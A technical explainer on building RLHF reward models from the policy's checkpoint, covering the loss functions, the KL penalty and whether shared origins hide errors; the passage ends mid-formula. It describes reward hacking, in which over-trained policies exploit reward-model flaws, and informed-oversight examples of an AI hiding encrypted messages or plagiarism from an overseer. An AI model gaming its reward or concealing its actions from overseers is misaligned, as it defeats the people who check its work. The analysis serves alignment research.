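# Initializing reward models from the policy's checkpoint: shared knowledge and shared blind spots

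## How a reward model is built from a language-model checkpoint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, using people's judgments of model responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Developers then train the policy to produce responses that score highly. They use RLHF because nobody has a formula for a faithful summary or a helpful answer, and paying people to grade every response in a training run would cost too much.

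Developers usually build a reward model by converting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a language model's weights, rather than starting from scratch. The checkpoint is often the policy's own or that of a closely related model. Defenders of this practice argue that the reward model then has the same knowledge as the policy, so it will not reward the policy for making things up. Critics worry that two networks with the same origin make the same mistakes, so the policy's errors go undetected. Which view is closer to the truth depends partly on what the two networks share and for how long, which in turn depends on how the reward model is built.

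### From raw text to preference pairs

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and complete example, a system OpenAI built to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers started with pretrained models, networks that had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining supplies nearly all the information such a network has about language and the world.

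The next step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example responses. The examples were about 120,000 Reddit posts, each paired with its poster's own short summary. Both the policy and the reward model started from the resulting checkpoint.

The team then sampled summaries from several sources, including the supervised model and later versions of the policy, and showed them in pairs to paid labelers, who picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these choices. The labels are noisy, so no reward model could predict every choice. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

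*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same pipeline to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so labelers produce more comparisons for the same reading time.

### The scoring head

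A language model of this kind turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and refines that list layer by layer. A final output layer converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next. To make a reward model, developers copy the checkpoint, discard the output layer and put in its place a linear head, a layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

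r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last token, w the head's weights and b a constant. The head uses the last token because the network processes text from left to right and has processed the whole response only at the end. In the standard recipe described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the outputs at all earlier tokens go unused.

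The head starts with random values, so its scores are meaningless at first. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and a hidden state of 1,280 numbers. Their head added about 1,280 weights, fewer than two for every million inherited from the language model. They said they started from a language model because a reward model has to understand language.

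Training then usually adjusts both the inherited layers and the head. This method has hardly changed since 2019. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, adds a random linear head to Qwen3 models and fine-tunes all the weights, much as the OpenAI teams did. Some variants take less compute. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) puts the head on the SFT checkpoint and trains it together with LoRA adapters, small added matrices that are trained in place of the inherited weights. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a one-billion-weight Llama model and trains only a somewhat larger head on 8,000 pairs. That reward model picked the preferred response in 60–61% of the pairs it had trained on, where guessing would give 50%. The small model and small dataset may explain the low accuracy as much as the frozen layers do.

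### The pairwise loss

Labelers supply choices, not grades, so the training procedure needs a way to get from choices to scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the reward-model version by writing each strength as e raised to the response's score. The probability that people prefer the chosen response then depends only on the difference between the two scores:

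P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen summary 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of σ(0.8), about 0.69, and a loss of −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.8, the probability about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Two equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

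The strength of the correction on each pair is 1 − σ(difference). In the example, it is 0.31 when the order is right and 0.69 when it is wrong, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin of a correct ranking widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the correction as largest when the two scores are close, which is slightly off, because it keeps growing as the model ranks the pair backwards by a wider margin.

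Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, so the scale has no natural zero and a score of 1.2 does not in itself mean "good". Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The loss also measures agreement with labelers, not truth. If labelers prefer a fluent falsehood to a clumsy correct answer, the loss falls when the reward model scores the falsehood higher.

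Most developers train on the preference data only once, because a large network soon starts to memorize the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues saw clear overfitting after more than one pass, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which built its reward model on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also got its best results from a single pass. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2* and found that a second pass sometimes helped.

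The resulting reward model is a useful but fallible predictor of human preferences. InstructGPT's reward models matched the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70%. In the summarization work, the larger reward model scored the original summary higher than a version with the people's roles swapped in 97% of cases. It was also biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

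### PPO and the KL penalty

In the last stage the policy, which starts from the supervised checkpoint, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

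R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

The fraction compares how likely the response is under the current policy, π, with how likely it was under the supervised model, π_SFT. The average of its logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the supervised model. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

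Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. If a response has become 100 times as likely as it was under the supervised model, the log ratio is about 4.6 and the deduction is about 0.09. The log ratio would have to reach 40 for the penalty to cancel the gap of 0.8 in the worked example, so at this setting the penalty restrains the policy but still lets it change considerably. Lambert notes in his course slides that developers of reasoning models, which are often trained against automatic checks of the answer instead of a reward model, have frequently dropped the KL penalty altogether.

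PPO also needs a value function, a network that estimates how much reward a partly written response will earn. Stiennon and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model's weights. The policy, reward model and value function were the same size, and all three were derived from supervised checkpoints of the same kind.

### Best-of-n and reward hacking

A reward model can also improve output without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, four responses receive 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the system returns the first. Because the policy's weights don't change, many reward models can rank the same fixed set of responses, which makes best-of-n a convenient way to test them. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16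 responses to each prompt.

Either method can optimize an imperfect score too far, which leads to reward hacking, where the reward model's score rises without a matching rise in real quality. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately caused this by training policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light training produced summaries that people liked better, but further training made the summaries worse in people's judgment while the reward model still predicted a high preference for them. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-trained policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a crudely worded demand for a change of policy. The same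 odd phrases appeared in summaries of very different posts.

Any reader would spot that failure at once, but a shared blind spot is harder to catch. The policy makes an error, and the reward model doesn't penalize it because both networks have the same gap in knowledge or the same misconception. The response may be fluent, and a labeler who doesn't know the subject could miss the error too.

### A shared start and shared weights

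When developers copy the checkpoint, the future reward model and the future policy are identical except for the output layer. Developers then train the reward model on preference pairs and freeze it. PPO updates only the policy's weights, so the reward model doesn't inherit any new habits or mistakes the policy picks up during PPO. The two still share whatever both retain from the checkpoint. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights, so a policy and a reward model from the same checkpoint may be more similar there than after a long PPO run.

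Some developers retrain the reward model as the policy changes. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest output and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Each time they started from the original language model with a new random head, rather than from the current policy, so the policy's changes affected the reward model only through the comparison data. Developers can also start a later reward model from the improved policy, which gives the two networks a more recent checkpoint in common.

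"The same model" can therefore mean several things, and the evidence on shared knowledge and shared errors comes from all of them:

- *Same pretraining only.* The networks descend from one pretrained model but went through different fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues built some reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and used them to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from the same pretrained Llama with its own data.
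- *Same fine-tuned checkpoint.* The reward model and the policy both start from one SFT model, as in the Reddit summarizer. Malik and colleagues have this arrangement too, where a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT trains Tulu 3 8B SFT.
- *Same checkpoint but different size.* The phrase is loose, because networks of different sizes cannot hold the same weights. They share a model family, its training text and perhaps its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion weights for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion, since reward models of the largest size were expensive and trained unstably. The 6-billion model had its own history as well. "Mostly for historical reasons" it started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, although starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results.
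- *One live network in both roles.* A single set of weights both writes the responses and judges them, so an update made for one role can change the other straight away. Only here do the policy and the reward model go on sharing weights once training is under way.

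## What developers did and the reasons they gave

OpenAI's researchers described the reward model's starting checkpoint in only a sentence or two for their early systems. Meta's Llama 2 team later presented starting from the policy's checkpoint as a protection against hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. Some developers of more recent systems have given other reasons, and others have given none.

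### OpenAI's early systems

Ziegler and colleagues gave only one requirement for a reward model, that it understand language, and almost any capable language model would meet it. To explain why they returned to the original model at each retraining, they refer readers to their failed attempts to train one network as both policy and reward model. The original model was plain GPT-2 for some tasks, but for those that involved continuing a passage of fiction in a given style, they had already fine-tuned it on a collection of books, so the policy and the reward model shared that training too.

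Stiennon and colleagues moved the starting point to the supervised checkpoint without giving a reason, although they explained other choices. For example, they kept the value function separate from the policy because its updates could otherwise damage the pretrained policy early in training. They also trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data, because the data order and the head's random starting values both affected the results. Two reward models from one checkpoint can therefore differ by chance alone, which is a reason to distrust any comparison of checkpoints based on one run of each.

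The team sometimes used a reward model and a policy of different sizes. In some best-of-n experiments, a reward model with 6.7 billion weights chose among 128 or 256 summaries written by a policy with 1.3 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues write in the main text of the InstructGPT paper that they started the reward model from the SFT model, but they specify only in the appendix that it came from a GPT-3 model tuned on public datasets. These were nine datasets, mostly tests of reading comprehension, science knowledge and common sense. The policies started from pretrained GPT-3 models without that tuning and made two passes over the labelers' example responses, with some pretraining text mixed in. At 6 billion weights, the policy and reward model therefore shared at most their pretraining.

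Ouyang and colleagues' remark that plain GPT-3 and the SFT model gave similar results is the closest thing to a test of the starting checkpoint in these three OpenAI papers. They give no numbers and don't specify whether the results were similar in reward model accuracy or in the quality of the trained policy. All three candidates were GPT-3 models, so the remark suggests that the fine-tuning stage made little difference, but it isn't evidence about whether the two networks should share their pretraining.

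Ouyang and colleagues accepted that a 175-billion-parameter reward model might predict preferences better, but it required more compute and was less stable. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models "led to equally strong PPO models". Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

The largest InstructGPT policy learned from a reward model about one twenty-ninth its size, which had presumably retained far fewer facts. If a gap in knowledge leads a reward model to favor hallucinations, the problem should appear in this system. Yet the InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41% of the time) on tasks such as summarization where the answer should use only the text supplied. This is limited evidence that the gap did no harm, because a reward model can check a summary against the prompt without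 knowing anything about the subject.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is a better test of knowledge. Most of the PPO-trained models made small but significant gains over GPT-3 on it, so a less knowledgeable reward model evidently did not rule out progress on truthfulness. But Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, so these gains can't be compared with results from a 175-billion-parameter reward model, and a more knowledgeable one might have produced larger gains. During training data collection, they also told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, so even a reward model that could detect false statements would not always have learned to score them lower.

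### Llama 2 and the "information mismatch"

Llama 2-Chat is the conversational version of Llama 2, a family of openly released models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion weights. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described training two reward models for it, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and starting both from "pretrained chat model checkpoints". They argued that this means 'the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows', which prevents "an information mismatch, which could result in favoring hallucinations".

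The argument has three steps. Both networks get their knowledge from pretraining; copying the checkpoint gives the reward model the same knowledge as the chat model; and a reward model with that knowledge will not favor the chat model's made-up claims for lack of knowledge. The first two steps are nearly true by construction, at least before preference training begins. The third needs more support, because the reward model may learn to match labelers' choices from tone, length or formatting and leave much of its inherited knowledge unused. "Prevents" is also a strong word, since copying the checkpoint can remove a difference in knowledge between the two networks but cannot supply a fact that neither has.

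The phrase "pretrained chat model checkpoints" is ambiguous, because a pretrained model ordinarily has not yet had any chat training. Touvron and colleagues may have meant the supervised chat model, one of the five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat that they trained with human feedback, or, more loosely, the pretrained Llama 2. They mention only "knowledge acquired in pretraining", which all of these models would have. The choice of checkpoint matters more for the worry about shared blind spots. A reward model copied from the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat would start with whatever habits that version had picked up from earlier reward models, whereas one copied from the pretrained Llama 2 would not.

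Touvron and colleagues ran controlled comparisons, or ablations, on other parts of the reward model. They tried a loss that demands a wider gap between two scores when the labeler had a strong preference, and average accuracy on their helpfulness test rose from 62.5% to as much as 63.0%. With an extra loss term for safety, the safety model caught 90.4% of unsafe responses, up from 73.0%. They also varied the reward model's size and the amount of preference data, and found that more of either generally helped. None of these experiments changed only the starting checkpoint, so they did not test the hallucination argument, which rests on its plausibility.

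Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on factual questions, but when the researchers examined the responses, they found cases where both models had answered correctly and the raters had preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. They warn that these results do not indicate either model's hallucination rate.

The rationale also fits the smaller chat models less well. For the first four rounds of training with human feedback, Meta relied on rejection sampling, in which the chat model trains on the winners of best-of-n sampling. Only the 70-billion-parameter model wrote responses for this stage, and the smaller models trained on its winning responses. Suppose the large model correctly gave the date of an obscure treaty and the reward model scored the response highly. A 7-billion-parameter model that had never learned the date would still be trained to state it, and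 could learn to give precise dates whether or not it knows them. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this transfer for future work. They later added PPO, in which the reward model scores each model's own responses.

The team also collected new preference data to deal with drift. As the chat model improves, its responses look less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly. Before each new round of tuning, the team therefore gathered comparisons of responses from the latest chat models. Labels arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Because this remedy changes the training data, it would work for any reward model, however it was initialized. It can even correct a blind spot that the reward model shares with the policy, if a labeler notices the error.

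Touvron and colleagues also checked for reward hacking with a second, more general reward model trained on a range of open preference datasets. They saw no sign that the main reward models' scores were rising without real improvement. They suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, and did not attribute the result to the shared checkpoint.

When Llama 2's developers compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, their own reward models gave it a larger advantage than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still favored the latest version more than 60% of the time. The developers acknowledged that their reward model might be biased toward their own chat model. The models' common origin could produce such a bias, but so could the months spent training the chat model to score well on those same reward models, and the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

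### Reward models and judges since late 2024

Several recent systems replace the scoring head with a language model that reasons in text about a response before scoring it. Developers often call this judge a generative reward model. The examples below show how varied the practice has become, but they come from too few developers to show how common each choice is.

Some teams initialize the reward model from another company's model. *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Its developers trained four versions with different settings on an open preference dataset and averaged their weights. They had found that some reward models with high scores on the public benchmark RewardBench did badly in their own tests, so they also measured how often the reward model picked a correct answer to a mathematics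 problem in best-of-n sampling. Such a test favors the reward model that performs best, whichever model it started from, but success in mathematics is little evidence that a reward model can detect false claims in history or medicine.

Nvidia has made a similar choice on a larger scale. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 235 billion weights, to score a policy from its own Nemotron family. The paper argues that generative reward models handle unfamiliar responses better than Bradley-Terry models do, and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. This argument supports using a generative judge, but it would apply equally to one built from a Nemotron checkpoint. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same Qwen model as its judge and cited Nemotron 3 Nano as the precedent. Reusing a recipe that has worked saves effort, but it adds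 no independent evidence about which checkpoint is best.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's researchers describe a new variant of the judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra, an earlier model in the family. They say they penalized long reasoning while training this variant so that it would use fewer tokens and speed up the policy's training. They do not identify the judge's starting checkpoint in their account of this stage. The judge previously compared the policy's responses with one another, but it now compares each of them with a fixed response from Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model. This change could matter for shared errors. If two responses from one policy contain the same false claim, comparing them gives neither an advantage, whereas a response from another model family may get the fact right. The judge still has to recognize which response is correct, and Nvidia's researchers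 do not present the change as a remedy for shared errors.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, took the opposite approach. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the laboratory used DeepSeek-V3 itself to give feedback on open-ended questions, taking a vote over several of the model's verdicts. In support, the developers reported that DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0 on RewardBench, about level with the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 89.6 with voting over six verdicts. These scores show that DeepSeek-V3 was a capable judge of other models' responses, but not how well it catches its own mistakes, because RewardBench is older than the model and contains none of its responses. Voting cancels errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but not those caused by a firm misconception, which all six verdicts will repeat.

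DeepSeek had dropped conventional reward models by the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that simple rules or tests cannot check, the policy network also acts as the judge, scoring responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. The developers say that the model can bring its full reasoning ability to the evaluation, which makes the scores "highly robust", and that it needs only a small set of human annotations. A developer can easily verify the saving on annotation, but the claim of robustness is harder to assess because their explanation doesn't compare the policy's verdicts with those of an independent judge. Of the reasons these recent developers gave, the one about reasoning ability is the closest to Llama 2's argument, since both treat the policy's capabilities as useful for judging. But DeepSeek's reasoning is about the ability to evaluate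 and doesn't mention hallucinations.

Developers can also initialize a reward model from a judge instead of from the policy. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system that predicts suitable products and writes explanations for its suggestions. Its developers first trained a judge to grade the output, then built a smaller, faster reward model from the judge's checkpoint, "inheriting its learned evaluation knowledge". The reason they gave concerns skill at grading, not whether the reward model knows the same facts as the policy.

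Other developers avoid the choice by not using a separate reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company JetBrains trained its Mellum 2 model only on prompts whose answers a program can check, because the developers feared that a reward model's noise could overwhelm the training signal. Such a program has no pretraining in common with the policy, so it cannot inherit the policy's misconceptions. The method works for code and mathematics, but many open-ended questions cannot be checked this way.

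### What a working recipe can establish

Most of these systems improved by their developers' own measures, so the recipes can work. But developers usually changed several things at once, so the results don't show whether giving the policy and reward model a common origin, or separate ones, caused the improvement.

On Meta's helpfulness test, Llama 2's reward model agreed with labelers 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 and about 53% for two public reward models built on unrelated language models. These results don't isolate the effect of shared ancestry, because the reward models also differed in training data and size. Meta had trained its reward model on more than a million of its own comparisons, and the test consisted of further comparisons from the same collection, so Touvron and colleagues expected it to win.

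Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles from each of their models. The original GPT-2 produced only 6 accurate summaries in each set, while the policy trained with human feedback produced 26 for Reddit and 29 for news. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, and copied sentences are usually true to the text they came from. Copying explains the gain in accuracy, which might otherwise look like support for Llama 2's argument because the policy and reward model had started from the same checkpoint. The researchers suspected that their labelers had checked for copying because it was quick, and they could not establish that the reward model had learned anything more sophisticated than to reward copying.

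To isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, a developer would have to train several reward models of the same size on the same preferences, changing only the checkpoint. Each version would need several random seeds, for the reason Stiennon and colleagues found. The developer would then train the same policy against each reward model and count false acceptances, which are high scores for wrong responses, instead of relying on general preference ratings. Some researchers have since run parts of this experiment, training policies with matched and mismatched reward models.

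## Why shared knowledge could expose errors or hide them

A reward model copied from the policy's checkpoint starts with both the policy's knowledge and its misconceptions. Llama 2 argues that the shared knowledge helps the reward model catch errors, while the opposite worry is that the shared misconceptions lead it to accept them. Both can be true of different responses from the same policy. The disagreement is over how often the reward model accepts the policy's wrong responses.

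### From a stored fact to a lower score

Suppose a policy gives the wrong year for a treaty. For shared knowledge to expose the error, the checkpoint must represent the right year, preference training must make the reward model's score depend on it, and the score must still depend on it when the policy learns to write new responses.

The checkpoint may lack the fact, which could be why the policy made the error. Even a network that correctly completes "The treaty was signed in" may not detect a wrong year in text it is given. The standard head also takes only the last token's hidden state as input, so a wrong year in a long answer can affect the score only if that state contains information about it.

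Preference training is the weakest step, because labels record only which response people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named his successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't record which of these qualities decided the choice.

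Liu, Shi and Sun explain that training a linear head on fixed hidden states amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' hidden states. One number in the hidden state might be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and another might be 1 for a detailed, cautious answer and 0 for a curt one. If the head gives them weights a and c, GPT-4's answer scores a + c higher than the other. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the choice as well as weights of 0 and 2, although the second pair gives truth no weight. Comparing a curt true answer with a detailed false one could distinguish the two explanations, but only if labelers recognize which answer is true.

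Now take pairs that differ only in truth. If labelers pick the true response a fraction q of the time, the loss is lowest when

a = log [q / (1 − q)]

If labelers pick the true response 90% of the time, the reward model learns a weight of about 2.2. If they guess, it learns a weight of 0, so the fact doesn't affect the score even if the checkpoint represents it perfectly. If they hold a common misconception and pick the true response only 40% of the time, the weight is about −0.4, and the reward model learns to score the true response lower.

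A reward model can learn to favor true claims even if labelers don't know every fact. Suppose they recognize the truth 95% of the time on a fifth of topics and guess on the rest. Overall they pick the true response 59% of the time, and a reward model with a single weight for truth across all topics would learn a weight of about 0.36. It would then favor true claims even on topics that no labeler understands, because the labels teach a general preference for truth and the facts come from the checkpoint. But the network can fit the labels better by learning which topics labelers know, with a weight for truth of about 2.9 on those topics and 0 on the rest.

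A reward model's scores can depend on truth in the training comparisons but stop doing so as the policy's responses drift away from them. Other features can also easily outweigh a weak dependence on truth. If truth adds 0.36 to the score and detail adds 1, a detailed falsehood outscores a curt truth by 0.64, and a policy trained on these scores will learn to add detail whether or not its claims are true.

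### Ignorance, misconception and unused knowledge

A reward model can accept a false claim because neither it nor the policy has learned the relevant fact, because both have learned the same error, or because the reward model has learned the fact but its score doesn't depend on it. These cases need different remedies.

When neither network has the fact, the policy's answers tend to vary. Asked ten times for the treaty's date, it may give six different years. The reward model has no basis for choosing among them, so its score depends on tone and detail. Any reward model that lacks the fact has this problem, whether or not it started from the policy's checkpoint. Replacing the reward model with a better-informed one, or letting it consult a reference work, could help.

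Shared ignorance can be useful if the checkpoint represents its own uncertainty. The reward model could then learn to give low scores to confident claims on subjects where it is uncertain. Because the policy has the same gaps, those are the subjects where it would be guessing. A reward model with more knowledge would also penalize most of the guesses, but it would give high scores to those that happened to be right. The reward model can learn to penalize confident guesses in this way only if labelers preferred admissions of uncertainty often enough.

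When the policy and the reward model share a misconception, the error is consistent. If both have learned the wrong year for an event, for example, the policy gives that year almost every time, and the reward model may score the right year lower when it does appear. Drawing more samples then doesn't help, because the reward model still prefers the wrong answer. A reward model initialized from a different model has its clearest advantage in this case, provided its training text didn't teach it the same misconception.

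If the reward model encodes the fact but doesn't use it, replacing the checkpoint with another that also encodes the fact achieves little. The developer needs better labels, for example from people who look up each claim before choosing. The developer can diagnose the problem by asking the original checkpoint the question several times. Scattered answers suggest that it lacks the fact, the same wrong answer each time suggests that it has learned something false, and the right answer suggests that it encodes the fact but the reward model's score doesn't reflect it. This test is rough because a network may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly.

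### Average accuracy and false acceptance

The case against a shared checkpoint also depends on three premises: the policy's errors cluster where its checkpoint has gaps or misconceptions, the reward model has the same faults, and preference training doesn't correct them. If all three hold, the reward model's mistakes fall mainly on the policy's wrong answers. It therefore accepts more of those answers than its average accuracy would suggest, and reinforcement learning makes them more common.

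These premises can fail too. A policy chooses its tokens partly at random, so it sometimes writes a wrong year to which its own checkpoint assigns a low probability. A reward model initialized from that checkpoint may detect the error. Labelers can also correct a misconception they notice.

How well a reward model filters out a policy's errors depends on which answers it misjudges, as well as how many. Suppose the policy answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and the reward model accepts or rejects each answer. If an independent reward model is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers, it accepts 6 of the 30 wrong answers and 56 of the 70 right ones, so 9.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose another reward model also makes 20 mistakes, but all of them are on the policy's wrong answers. It accepts 20 wrong answers and all 70 right ones, so 22.2% of the accepted answers are wrong.

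| Reward model | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 6 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 9.7% |
| All mistakes on the policy's errors | 80% | 20 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 22.2% |
| Independent | 60% | 12 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 22.2% |
| All mistakes on right answers | 80% | 0 of 30 | 50 of 70 | 0% |

By this measure, the reward model that shares the policy's blind spots does no better than an independent one with only 60% accuracy. The model with shared blind spots is still better than no reward model, which would leave 30% of the answers wrong, and it never rejects a right answer. The last row shows the best case for Llama 2's argument at this accuracy, in which shared knowledge exposes every error and the reward model's only mistakes are rejecting right answers.

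In general, if the policy is wrong a fraction e of the time, and the reward model accepts a fraction f of the wrong answers and h of the right ones, then

wrong share of accepted answers = ef / [ef + (1 − e)h]

Average accuracy is e(1 − f) + (1 − e)h, so f has little effect on it when the policy is usually right. Suppose the policy now answers 300 questions and again gets 30 wrong. A reward model that accepts 20 of those and all 270 right answers is 93.3% accurate, and 6.9% of the answers it accepts are wrong. An independent reward model that is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers accepts 216 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 2.7% of the answers it accepts are wrong. As policies improve, high average accuracy therefore becomes weaker evidence that a reward model catches the remaining errors.

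Real reward models score responses rather than accept or reject them. In best-of-n sampling, a response containing a false claim is selected if it outscores the other responses to the same prompt. In PPO, such a response becomes more common, roughly, if it scores above the policy's average. A reward model can therefore mark a response down for a doubtful claim and still reinforce that claim, if the alternatives score lower.

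### The informed overseer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general argument for shared knowledge in 2016. He considered an agent that learns from the scores of an overseer, who could be a person or a team. An overseer who sees only the finished action doesn't know how the agent produced it, and may need to know that to recognize a bad action. For example, someone who wants original art may be unable to judge a painting without knowing which earlier works the agent drew on. The overseer could check which works the agent had looked up, but would need new techniques to find out whether it had drawn on works memorized in its weights.

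*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) applied the argument to a system that writes novels. Even if the system is less intelligent than its human overseer, it might plagiarize without being caught, because disguising a stolen novel is easier than detecting the theft. In a starker example, a system replaces the random lowest-order bits of cat pictures with encrypted messages. An overseer without the key can't tell these pictures from innocent ones, however intelligent it is. Christiano concluded that an overseer needs to know whatever the agent knows about the quality of an action, and that being cleverer than the agent is not enough.

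Jessica Taylor's 2016 article *Informed oversight* expresses the requirement as an efficient estimate of the action's true value, meaning that the agent cannot predict whether the overseer's score is too high or too low. Taylor writes that letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes could achieve this, but that the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent's mind is organized.

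Copying the checkpoint is an easy way to approach this condition, because the reward model inherits the policy's knowledge without anyone having to interpret the weights. But the condition does not rule out a shared misconception. If both networks have learned the same wrong year for the treaty, the policy cannot predict the reward model's error, so the wrong score still meets the condition.

Critics of Christiano's argument asked why an overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it did not understand, or require the agent to explain its actions. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent limited to well-understood actions would be less capable than its competitors. An explanation might not convey what the agent had learned from complicated patterns in its training data. Giving the overseer the same data would not be enough either,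 since it might not learn the same things. Copying the weights addresses this last problem better than sharing the data, although the reward model's score may still not reflect the knowledge it inherited.

William Saunders suggested making penalties larger when detection is rare, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If an overseer catches a forbidden action only once in 100 times, a penalty 100 times as large gives the same expected penalty as certain detection. The proposal assumes that the agent correctly models how the penalties work, so it is aimed at agents that could deliberately conceal something. It does not work against a misconception that the policy and reward model share, because a reward model that never detects the error never applies the penalty.

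### How training finds errors the policy does not know about

Another objection to Christiano's argument is more directly relevant to reward models. Without intending to fool the overseer, the agent may produce something that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation, and training then reinforces whatever produced it. One defender of informed oversight replied that many natural attacks depend on something the agent knows and the overseer doesn't, so giving the overseer that knowledge would stop them. The critic answered that other kinds of attack would still be possible.

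The critic is right that a policy can exploit an error without representing it as an error. The error only has to appear among the samples and receive a high score. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores these above all others. Best-of-n then selects one about 15% of the time with 16 samples and about 92% of the time with 256. PPO also makes such responses more common in later batches.

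How much damage a scoring error does depends partly on how often the policy produces the response in question. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, each response y has its own adjustable score inside the policy, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. During training the logit changes at the rate

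π(y) × [r(y) − V]

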